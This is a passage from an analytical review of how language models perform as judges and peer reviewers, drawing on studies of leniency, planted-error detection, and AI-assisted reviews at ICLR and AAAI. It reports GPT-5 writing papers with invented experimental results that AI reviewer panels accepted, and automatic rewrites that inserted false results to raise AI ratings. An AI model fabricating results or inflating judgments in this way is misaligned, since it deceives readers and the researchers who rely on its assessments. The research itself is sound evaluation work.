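On average, the explanations moved the criterion towards acceptance but had no clear effect on discriminability. The mean criterion shifted by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, with 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Mean discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with intervals that included zero. By the formulas above, d′ rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for Qwen3-VL-8B and fell from 0.67 to 0.41 for InternVL3.5-8B, though these changes are uncertain because there were so few answers.

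Most of these judges became more likely to accept both right and wrong answers when the answer came with an explanation. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the gains on right answers nearly offset the losses on wrong ones. An explanation ought to help a careful judge, since an argument for a wrong answer usually has to misdescribe the image somewhere.

Persuasive arguments lowered the true negative rate by 12.5 points on average, about as much as plain justifications did (12.7). The judges evidently reacted to arguments that fitted the answer, rather than to extra text alone. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

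They did so even on questions they could answer themselves. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, they rejected 84% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. A checkable answer therefore provides limited protection against distraction, because a judge that can find the right answer may not rely on it.

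### Errors planted in scientific papers

A researcher can add a known fault to a scientific paper and check whether an LLM reviewer detects it, even though nobody can certify that a long paper has no other faults. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited 133 accepted papers on artificial intelligence so that their claims no longer followed from their results. One edit changed a claim to have beaten certain earlier methods into a claim to have beaten all existing models. The researchers made 391 versions with such faults and 540 with harmless changes, such as British spelling.

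Twelve review systems, built on models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed the originals and the edited versions. The damaging edits had no significantly larger effect than the harmless ones on any system's ratings, share of positive comments or number of comments about soundness.

To check that the measures worked, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted fault and lowered its rating. The gap between its reactions to damaging and harmless edits was 1.70 standard deviations, averaged over the three measures. The largest gap for a real system was 0.13, and GPT-4.1's was 0.08.

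The edits were small, however, and a paper with one exaggerated claim may deserve almost the same rating as before. No humans reviewed the edited papers, so we don't know whether people would have reacted more strongly. Three annotators checked a sample and found that 90% of the edits made the paper less sound, but they agreed with each other only weakly on this.

Asking directly for errors is an easier test. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used models to plant 713 errors, each invalidating a main claim, in papers accepted at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. GPT-5 included the right passage in its top ten in 39.1% of cases, DeepSeek Reasoner 3.1 in 35.2%, Grok 4 in 23.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 21.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 19.8%.

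The best models of 2026 find more faults, at least in other tests. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They ranged from a slightly misquoted number to a conclusion that contradicted the abstract, and involved citations, calculations, mathematics or general consistency. The study used a short prompt, which was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and a detailed one with 978 lines of instructions on what to check. A panel of three language models decided whether each review had found the error. The table gives the share of errors found.

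| LLM reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 1.1% | 1.7% |

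Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models, runs code to check calculations and looks up the cited papers. OpenReviewer-8B is a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews. It found almost no errors, even in its own field, so training a model on human reviews doesn't guarantee that it can find them.

A reviewer that complains about everything would find many planted errors, so the researchers also counted false alarms on undamaged copies of the papers. For most systems, less than 10% of the criticisms were clearly false. This is a share of the criticisms raised, not of the sound papers or passages, so a system could have a low percentage and still raise at least one false criticism against every paper.

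On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 found more of the planted errors with the detailed prompt, while its criticisms of the undamaged copies fell from 131 to 69, and the clearly false ones from 12 to 9. Together, these counts suggest that the prompt made GPT-5.5 better at telling errors from sound passages, not just more likely to criticize.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 of them with high reasoning effort and 66 with reasoning off. GPT-5.4 found 60 with reasoning off, Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. The systems that found more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 in its best run, while Gemini made 203. Some of the differences may therefore come from a lower threshold for raising a problem, and the study didn't measure false alarms.

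Together, the systems found 93 of the errors. The seven they all missed were omissions, which are harder to notice than wrong sentences. In each case, Litvak had deleted something the paper needed, such as a statement that it reported every measure.

Detection rates from different tests aren't directly comparable. Litvak's first set of errors proved too easy for the models and was replaced with a harder one, so the 71% partly reflects how hard the final set was. *FLAWS* allowed only ten candidate passages per paper, so it is stricter than a test that counts a hit among 51 comments. The rise from 39% in 2025 to between 60% and 81% in 2026 probably reflects some real progress, but we can't say how much.

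None of these rates shows how often a reviewer would reject a faulty paper.

### Papers with invented results

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examined reviewers' comments and ratings. GPT-5 wrote papers that reported experiments nobody had run, and a panel of o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reviewed them. The researchers first had the panel rate 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions, then set the acceptance cut-off at 7 so that the panel would accept about the same share as the conference, 31.7%.

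At that cut-off, the panel accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented the results. The often-quoted 82% comes from the most successful set of papers and a lower cut-off of 6.67. The fabricated papers did at least as well as typical real ones, and inflation that affects all papers equally can't explain these acceptance rates, because the cut-offs came from the panel's own ratings of real papers.

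The acceptance rates are for the whole panel, but the study also reports how often each model flagged a paper as suspect. The table gives the range of these rates across six sets of fabricated papers in ordinary reviews. The last two columns come from a separate test with 50 fabricated and 50 real papers, in which the models' only task was to judge whether a paper contained fabricated or unsupported material.

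| Reviewer | Fabricated papers it questioned in a review | Questioned papers it still rated as acceptable | Fabricated papers flagged when asked | Real papers flagged when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 26–51% | 26–52% | 98% | 84% |
| o4-mini | 2–8% | 50–100% | 64% | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1–8% | 0–75% | 24% | 12% |

Reviewers often can't tell from a paper alone whether anyone ran the experiments, and the study had no human reviewers for comparison. Questioning a paper's integrity and still giving it an accepting score is harder to excuse. The figures for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 in that column are each based on only a few papers, but o3 questioned enough papers to show that such scores were common.

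When asked only about fabrication, o3 flagged 98% of the fabricated papers but also 84% of the real ones (d′ = 1.06). When it also had to write a full review, it flagged 82% of the fabricated papers and 45% of the real ones (d′ = 1.03). Its accuracy rose from 57% to 67% because its threshold for flagging a paper rose, while its ability to tell the two kinds apart stayed about the same. These estimates are rough because the test used only about 50 papers of each kind.

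Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, compared machine-written papers with human ones. For each of 100 ICLR submissions on ten topics, DeepSeek models wrote a matching paper from the same keywords. The models predicted the experimental results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers capped the predicted improvements so that the machine-written papers couldn't get higher ratings by reporting larger gains. The table gives the ratings from the study's revised version, which used models from 2026.

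| LLM reviewer | Mean rating, human papers | Mean rating, machine papers | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The researchers then chose the 15 pairs in which the machine-written paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. Two annotators with graduate-level training in computer science judged each pair without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33.3%), with three ties.

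Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps makes disagreement more likely, because of regression to the mean. The result therefore doesn't show what annotators would have preferred in all 100 pairs. Even if the annotators had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 would occur about a quarter of the time. They clearly didn't share the model's strong preference for these machine-written papers, but the evidence that they had the opposite preference is weak.

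Style may account for some of the model's preference, since the human papers also got higher ratings after a language model polished them. The subject seems to matter too. When human reviewers had given papers the same rating, the model rated those about the risks or failures of models 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than those proposing new methods.

### Scores drawn to the middle of the scale

A judge of graded work can be too generous to the weakest pieces and too harsh on the best. The Clock Drawing Test, a quick check for cognitive impairment, asks patients to draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had four models score 597 drawings, about 100 from each level. The reference was again a human score, so the right answer is less certain than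 with a planted error, but scoring with this rubric depends less on taste than rating a conference paper does.

GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5, although it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. The other models showed the same pattern.

Any imperfect rater would show some of this compression, because an error on a 0 can only go up and one on a 5 can only go down. An image model trained on human-scored clock drawings erred towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, compared with 34.0% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore compresses scores more than the image model does, but the difference is smaller than the counts at the ends of the scale suggest. Medical caution doesn't seem to be the cause, since GPT-5 gave even fewer top scores when the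 researchers removed all clinical language from the prompt.

Under Zhang and colleagues' screening rule, a score of 3 or less counts as a sign of impairment, so reading a 0 as a 1, or a 5 as a 4, doesn't change the outcome. This conflicts with their argument that errors at the extremes matter most for screening. Such errors matter more when a clinician wants to know how severe the impairment is.

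Most of the models were too strict at the screening cut-off. If we treat drawings that deserve a 4 or 5 as good, GPT-5 accepted 81% of the good drawings (the true positive rate) and rejected 88% of the others (the true negative rate). The rates were 45% and 97% for GPT-5.4, 31% and 96% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and 28% and 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge's leniency on one task is a poor guide to its leniency on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected most of the good drawings but accepted 84% of the valid programming feedback, and its successor in the table of image questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted 90% of the right answers.

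## Observation of reviews at real conferences

Conference reviewers may use a model to correct the grammar, draft the criticisms or write the whole review, but they can usually still choose the rating themselves. Researchers study how model use affects ratings by looking for signs of it in published reviews and comparing the ratings with those in other reviews of the same papers. These ratings had real consequences, unlike those in most experiments. But the reviewers chose whether to use a model, and outsiders can only estimate which of them did.

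### Detecting model use in a review

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran the 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote a text. They counted a review as LLM-assisted if this probability was below 0.5, so the group includes both edited and fully generated text. To measure false positives, they ran the detector on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023, written before ChatGPT appeared, and it flagged 1.7% of them.

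*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (January 2026) uses word frequencies instead. Models use some words, such as "delve", far more often than people do. Let P be the probability of a sentence under human word frequencies and Q its probability under a model's. The method assigns each sentence the probability

(1 − α)P + αQ

and finds the α that makes the whole text most probable. Sharma, Joachims and Dean counted a text as assisted if α was above 0.15. Their word frequencies came from abstracts of computer-science papers and from paraphrases of those abstracts by OpenAI models, so the method may work less well on reviews, or on text from Claude or Gemini. The two detectors flagged similar shares of the ICLR 2024 reviews, 17.4% for GPTZero and 15.5% for the word-frequency method, but similar totals don't show that they flagged the same reviews.

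ICML 2026 used watermarked PDFs to find reviewers who gave papers to a model after agreeing not to. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference flagged about 1% of reviews this way and rejected 497 papers as a result. Watermarks give stronger evidence of model use than word choice does, but they would miss a reviewer who used a model only to polish a draft.

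Detection errors distort the estimated share of assisted reviews, much as a judge's errors distort a pass rate. If the detector catches a proportion s of assisted reviews, has a false-positive rate of e and flags a share f of all reviews, the true share is

π = (f − e) / (s − e)

GPTZero flagged 17.4% of ICLR 2024 reviews, and its false-positive rate was 1.7%. If it caught every AI-assisted review, the true share of assisted reviews was about 16%. If it caught only half of them, the true share was about 33%.

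Errors also shrink the apparent effect on ratings, because each group contains some reviews that belong in the other. If a is the share of flagged reviews that are truly assisted and b the share of unflagged ones, then

observed gap = (a − b) × true gap

If GPTZero caught half of the assisted reviews, about 93% of the reviews it flagged and about 20% of those it didn't flag would be assisted. A true gap of 0.19 points between assisted and unassisted reviews would then appear as 0.14.

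That calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the rating. If GPTZero tends to flag polite, balanced prose, and polite reviewers give higher ratings, false alarms alone would create a rating gap. Reviews from before ChatGPT can be used to check this, because any difference in ratings between flagged and unflagged reviews then must have come from the detector or from the kind of reviewer it flags.

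### Assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

After subtracting the expected false positives, Russo Latona and colleagues estimated that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. This is a lower bound because they did not correct for reviews that GPTZero missed. When they counted only reviews with a probability below 0.05 of being human-written, the estimate was still above 7%. The journal version of *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used both commercial and open-source detectors and reported the same main figures.

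The researchers estimated the effect on ratings by comparing assisted and human reviews of the same paper, which removes differences in quality between papers. They used 3,357 papers with at least one assisted review and at least two human ones. Assisted reviews gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average (95% interval 0.08 to 0.19). Among pairs of reviews with different ratings, the assisted review gave the higher one in an estimated 53.4%.

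This gap is small compared with that of GPT-5-mini, which, working alone, rated papers from the previous year's conference and NeurIPS 2022 more than a point higher than the human reviewers did. The model also may not have caused the gap. Reviewers who use models may be busier, less experienced or more reluctant to reject a paper, and might have given the same ratings without help. Comparing reviews of the same paper can't rule this out, because the reviewers still differ. Random assignment could rule it out, and NeurIPS 2026 set up a trial that assigns volunteer reviewers to work with or without a model.

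A higher rating matters most when a paper is close to the acceptance threshold. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers that had exactly one assisted review with papers that had none. The papers in each pair had the same number of reviews, similar content, and identical human ratings except for one review. In their example, one paper has human ratings of 5 and 6 and an assisted rating of 8, while its match has human ratings of 5, 6 and 7.

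Papers with an assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted (p = 0.024). Among papers whose shared human ratings averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points, on top of an acceptance rate of 73.6%. The p-value for this group was also 0.024, but the researchers tested seven groups, so the evidence is weaker than the same p-value from a single test would be.

The increase in ratings also seems too small to explain the whole difference. In the ICLR 2024 and 2025 data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, an extra point in a paper's mean rating multiplied its odds of acceptance by about 28 (e^3.327). An extra 0.14 points in one of four reviews raises the mean by 0.035, which multiplies the odds by e^(3.327 × 0.035) = 1.12. That would lift a paper's chance of acceptance from 73.6% to 75.8%, a rise of less than half the estimated effect. The rest could be due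 to chance or to remaining differences between the matched papers. Area chairs may also have found the text of the assisted reviews more persuasive.

### Sorting papers by a held-out review

The effect averages 0.14 points but could be larger on weak papers. Testing this requires a measure of paper quality. The average human rating would be a misleading measure, because regression to the mean makes any new rating look generous on the papers that humans rated lowest.

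*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* avoids this by setting one human review aside. Its data cover over 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, but nearly all the NeurIPS and ICML papers had been accepted, so the evidence on weak papers comes from ICLR 2024 and 2025. The method has three steps:

1. For each paper, choose one human review at random and use its rating only to sort the paper into a group: 3 or lower, 5, 6, or 8 or higher.
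2. Within each group, average the ratings in the assisted reviews.
3. Compare this with the average rating in the remaining human reviews.

To see why this works, let T be a paper's quality and L(T) the extra points that assisted reviews give to a paper of that quality. The held-out human rating is T + e₁, another human rating is T + e₂, and an assisted rating is T + L(T) + e₃. If the three errors are independent and average zero, an unusually harsh held-out review has no influence on the other two. For papers with a held-out rating of h,

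average gap = E[L(T) | T + e₁ = h]

so the gap measures the leniency of assisted reviews towards the papers in that group.

For the weakest papers, assisted reviews gave ratings about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. The gap nearly disappeared for medium and strong papers. Russo Latona and colleagues also used a reference review and found a gap of 0.45 points when that review gave a rating of 1, though the interval was wide (0.13 to 0.78).

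These figures probably understate the leniency towards truly weak papers, because a single review is a poor measure of quality. Human reviews in these data averaged about 5.1. If two final ratings correlate at about 0.33, as at ICLR 2025, papers with a held-out rating of 3 have an expected quality of about 5.1 + 0.33 × (3 − 5.1) = 4.4. The weakest group therefore includes many ordinary papers that happened to get a harsh review, and assisted reviews gave ordinary papers little or nothing extra.

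The reviews were not fully independent. OpenReview had overwritten the original ratings, so Sharma and colleagues saw only the final ones, after the authors' replies and the discussion. They cite evidence that 75% to 81% of reviews do not change during this stage and that discussion pulls ratings together, which would shrink the gap. But if reviewers who use models are also quicker to raise their ratings after a reply, part of the gap arose only after the original ratings were given.

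Assisted reviews also agreed with the final decision less often than human ones, 73.8% of the time compared with 77.7%. The researchers counted a review as agreeing if it rated an accepted paper above 5 or a rejected paper 5 or below. Among papers with a held-out rating of 5, 91.6% of assisted reviews that disagreed recommended accepting a paper that the conference rejected.

### Apparent favouritism towards machine-written papers

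Authors also use models, and a model judge might give higher ratings to prose like its own. Sharma and colleagues applied their detector to papers as well as reviews. About 3% of the ICLR paper-review pairs involved a paper with signs of model use, and human reviewers gave these papers an average rating of 4.15, compared with 5.12 for other papers. The table shows how many extra points an assisted review gave to each kind of paper.

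| Comparison | Papers without signs of model use | Papers with signs of model use | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ICLR papers, adjusted for research area | +0.253 | +0.629 | 0.376 |
| Assisted and human reviews of the same paper | +0.244 | +0.340 | 0.096 |
| Accepted ICLR papers only, adjusted for research area | −0.051 | +0.082 | 0.134 |

The first row compares ratings of different papers, so the difference may not be favouritism. When the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, about three quarters of the difference disappeared, and the remaining 0.096 points could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

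Even this remainder may have nothing to do with who wrote the paper. The held-out review put 52% of the papers with signs of model use in the weakest group, compared with 27.5% of the others. Suppose assisted reviews add 0.45 points to every paper in that group and nothing elsewhere. They would then appear to favour machine-written papers by

(0.52 − 0.275) × 0.45 = 0.11

which is close to the observed 0.096. General leniency towards weak papers is therefore enough to explain the result.

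The third row is weaker evidence than it seems. A paper usually needs high ratings from most reviewers to be accepted, so looking only at accepted papers removes many cases in which an assisted reviewer was generous and the others were not. The 95% interval for the difference, −0.120 to 0.387, also includes the original estimate of 0.376.

Some evidence of favouritism remains. In a separate analysis of each quality group, the regression still found that assisted reviews gave machine-written papers of middling quality about half a point extra. Comparisons between reviews of the same paper did not confirm this, but they could easily have missed a moderate effect because the two middle groups contained only 66 and 65 papers with signs of model use. At NeurIPS 2025, the regression found an extra 0.183 points on a six-point scale (p = 0.031), which comparisons within papers again did not clearly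 confirm.

### GPT-4o as reviewer and as area chair

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR 2025 papers by itself, to separate the model's effect on reviews from that of the person using it. They gave it the conference's guidelines and did not ask it to be lenient or harsh. They avoided GPT-5 because it might have been trained on the published reviews.

GPT-4o's ratings were 1.62 points higher than the human average for papers without signs of model use and 2.25 points higher for papers with such signs. The study describes almost all of GPT-4o's ratings as between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper. ICLR's scale had no 7 that year, so this range probably refers to the average for each quality group, calculated from individual ratings of 6 and 8. Either way, the ratings were of very little use for telling which papers were good.

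Compression this strong can look like favouritism. A judge that gave every paper a 6.5 would seem to favour any group that humans rate lower. Human reviewers in the combined data rated machine-written papers 0.97 points lower, so that judge would appear to favour them by the same amount. GPT-4o appeared to favour them by only 0.63 points, and among accepted papers this apparent favouritism disappeared.

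Assisted reviews were far less inflated than GPT-4o's own. The researchers suggest this is because reviewers lower the model's rating, ask it to be critical, or use it only to expand on their own criticisms. But the average gap of 0.244 points could also arise if only about 15% of assisted reviewers copied the model's rating and the rest ignored it. This assumes that copied ratings are inflated by 1.62 points.

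GPT-4o was much stricter when it made the final decision. Area chairs weigh the reviews of a paper and recommend acceptance or rejection in a meta-review. The researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers, with their ratings, and asked only for a decision. It accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%), including all 44 that GPT-4o chose.

GPT-4o's strictness thus depended on the task, which counts against the idea that it is simply lenient. Other models' leniency similarly varied between programming feedback and clock drawings. GPT-4o's reviewer and area chair tasks differed in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. As a reviewer, GPT-4o read the paper and listed its strengths and weaknesses before rating it. As an area chair, it read other people's criticisms instead of the paper and answered only yes or no. It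 may also have taken the rating labels literally and rejected papers with several ratings just below the threshold, which human area chairs often accept.

Real area chairs who used models were, if anything, more lenient than others. The detector flagged 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews, though some area chairs may have triggered it by paraphrasing assisted reviews. Among papers with the same mean and spread of ratings, those with an assisted meta-review had 1.24 times the odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%. This effect is less certain than the study suggests, because its published 95% interval is too narrow to be right. With about 19,000 papers, the interval would be more than five times as wide even under ideal conditions.

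If area chairs had copied GPT-4o's decisions, they would have accepted fewer papers, not more. A more likely explanation is that area chairs use models more often for acceptances, where a summary is enough, and write the rejections themselves.

### Fully generated reviews at ICLR 2026

Baumann and colleagues used labels from Pangram, which makes a detector of machine-written text, for 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews of 19,490 papers. Pangram labelled 15,899 of the reviews (21%) as entirely machine-written. The label describes only the text, so some of these reviewers may have chosen the rating themselves.

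To check the labels, the researchers searched the authors' comments for complaints that a review was machine-written. They found 58, and Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews as fully generated and only 2 as fully human. This is reassuring, but the complaints probably concern the most obvious cases. Pangram had also put its labels online, and a complaint from an author who had already seen them would not be an independent check. False positives seem to be a minor problem, because an earlier evaluation found almost none among ICLR 2022 reviews, and even a rate of 1% would account for only about 600 of the 15,899 labels.

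Baumann and colleagues then tested how well the average rating from each kind of review predicted whether a paper was accepted.

| Papers included | Number of papers | AUC, human ratings | AUC, ratings in fully generated reviews | AUC, all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind | 8,015 | 0.822 | 0.710 | 0.884 |
| At least two reviews of each kind | 1,850 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.879 |

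The researchers conclude that human ratings are more informative than generated ones. Part of the gap arises because most papers had more human reviews than generated ones, and averaging more ratings reduces noise. If two ratings of the same paper correlate at 0.18, as human ratings did at ICLR 2026, a single rating correlates with quality at 0.42 and an average of three at 0.63. Requiring at least two reviews of each kind cut the gap from 0.112 to 0.047.

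As in the earlier AUC comparisons, the human ratings also had the advantage of helping to determine the decisions. Generated reviews had some influence too, since reviewers had submitted them as their own, but they were usually in the minority, and area chairs could discount the ones they recognized. The higher AUC for all ratings together doesn't prove that generated reviews add information about quality, because it may only show that area chairs counted them.

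The researchers also ran their own AI reviewers on 60 ICLR 2026 papers and demanded "incredibly high standards" in the prompt. GPT-5.1's ratings still averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's averaged 6.1, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.49, but with human ratings at only 0.15.

GPT-5.1's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.26 and Claude's at 0.12. These correlations are low, but human reviewers' ratings of the same 60 papers correlated with each other at only 0.14. By this measure, the models predicted a human reviewer's rating about as well as another human did.

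The agreement between the models is more informative. Suppose the only thing they had in common was the judgment of quality that human reviewers share. A single human rating correlates with that judgment at √0.18 = 0.42, so GPT-5.1 would correlate with it at 0.26/0.42 = 0.61 and Claude at 0.12/0.42 = 0.28. The two models should then correlate with each other at

0.61 × 0.28 = 0.17

The observed 0.49 is much higher, and its 95% interval, roughly 0.27 to 0.66, excludes 0.17. The inputs are also rough because there are so few papers, but the models seem to share preferences that human reviewers don't, which limits what a panel of such models can add. These preferences could reflect shared errors or aspects of quality that humans overlook.

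Baumann and colleagues found that the text of AI reviews was also more alike. They scored the similarity between reviews on a scale where 1 means the same content and wording. Fully generated reviews of different ICLR papers averaged 0.486, and all others averaged 0.467, but about half of this difference disappeared when they compared reviews of similar length. The difference was much larger in their own simulation. One stock phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in ICLR's generated reviews appeared in 0.8% of a sample. The simulation used one prompt for all papers, whereas real reviewers presumably used many prompts and models, so it probably exaggerates how uniform AI reviews are in practice.

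Rewriting the 60 papers automatically, without any new research, raised the AI reviewers' ratings by 0.45 points on average. Most of the changes were cosmetic, such as more confident wording, but a manual check of five papers with large gains also found invented results. The rise therefore reflects both style and false content. No human reviewers rated the rewritten papers, so it is unclear whether the changes would have influenced people less.

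Baumann and colleagues argue from this evidence that current AI systems should not write reviews. They think different human reviewers make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, while one model's preferences would affect every paper it reviews. The correlations support this concern about relying on one or two models, but the study doesn't show that replacing a single human review with an AI one would make decisions worse.

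### Official AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI-26 added official AI reviews to its human ones, and avoided the problem of inflated ratings in them by having the AI give no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web. The system then criticized and revised its draft. It finished all the reviews in less than a day, at under $1 per paper.

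Authors, reviewers and senior committee members could fill in a survey about individual reviews, and the conference received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table gives the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Advantage of AI reviews |
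|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not considered before | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | −0.38 |

The survey was voluntary, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond. Authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall differences also partly reflect who answered. Authors favoured AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, perhaps because low ratings in human reviews annoyed them and the AI reviews gave no ratings. However, authors found the AI reviews more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected, so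 disappointment alone doesn't explain the preference.

Respondents were less impressed by the system's overall judgment, and the most common complaint about the pilot in the written comments was that AI reviews often misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. About 49% of committee members who responded thought the AI review had missed something a human would probably have caught, while 47% thought it had found something a human would have struggled to catch.

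A test with planted errors suggests one reason for the weak overall judgment. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 64% of them, and a single prompt found 43%. The stage that looked for errors concerning a paper's significance found 53% of them, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system lost some when it combined its findings.

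Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. Every paper in the full review phase received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for measuring whether the reviews affected acceptance. People can also value AI reviews as extra feedback without supporting their use to make decisions. In the AAAI survey, 61.5% of respondents expected AI reviews to be useful in future, but in a separate survey cited by Baumann and colleagues, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

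## Randomized trials on human reviewers, and how the models compare

A model's faults are a reason to prefer human reviewers only if people share them to a lesser degree. Researchers have measured several of these faults in people through randomized trials, which use chance to decide what each person sees. Any difference between the groups then comes from either luck or what the researchers changed. The trials described here did not include language models, so comparing people with models mostly means comparing results from separate experiments.

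### How often two human committees disagree

The two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees each covered about a tenth of the submissions. In 2014, as *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* describes, the organizers picked 170 papers and randomly divided the reviewers into two groups. In 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues did not tell the committees which papers were duplicated. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of papers in 2014 (43 of 166) and 23.0% in 2021 (203 of 882).

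The 2021 total includes 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. These count as agreement, although neither committee reached a decision on them. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. Review therefore seems to have been about as consistent in 2021 as in 2014, when the conference was less than a fifth of the size.

A committee accepted 26% of those 764 papers overall. It accepted 49% of the papers that the other committee had accepted and 18% of those that the other had rejected, so one committee's verdict weakly predicts another's. Many of the disagreements were close calls. If papers that area chairs had marked as candidates for moving up or down count as agreement, the 23.0% disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, the two committees were each unanimous and reached opposite verdicts.

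In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviewed 52 published experiments on working review systems at journals, conferences and funding agencies. He concludes that peer review is better at filtering out unacceptable work than at ranking good work. This fits the NeurIPS result that the two committees chose very few of the same papers to highlight.

Disagreement this large makes biases in human reviewers hard to measure. Two reviewers of the same paper often differ by a point or two, so a trial needs many reviewers to detect an average shift of half a point.

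### Revising a first score

Conference reviewers often leave their scores unchanged after the authors reply. At ACL 2018, a conference on language processing, only 13% of scores changed. Reviewers may be anchoring on their first score, or the replies may be weak. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023), Liu, Jecmen and colleagues designed a trial to separate these explanations. They wrote a fake paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops, and asked 108 researchers, nearly all PhD students, to review it during a video call.

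1. The control group saw an animated figure in which the tool improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a scale of 1 to 5. The experimental group saw the animation stuck on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23.
2. Everyone scored the paper.
3. The experimenter told the experimental group that the figure should have moved, and asked them to reload the page. The animation now worked.
4. The experimental group could then revise their scores.

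It was important that the error looked like a technical fault, because if the authors had seemed responsible, reviewers might reasonably have held it against them even after a correction. Participants also believed the study was about animated figures, so they had no reason to guard against anchoring.

| Mean score | Experimental group, frozen figure | Experimental group, after the correction | Control group |
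|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

Liu and colleagues compared the groups using a statistic called A, the AUC for distinguishing control scores from experimental ones, where 0.5 means no difference. With the frozen figure, A was 0.64 (p = 0.0096) for the evaluation score, which rates how well the evidence supports the paper's conclusions, and 0.59 (p = 0.058) for the overall score. After the correction, A was 0.49 for the evaluation score and 0.50 for the overall score (p = 0.61 for both), so they found no evidence of anchoring.

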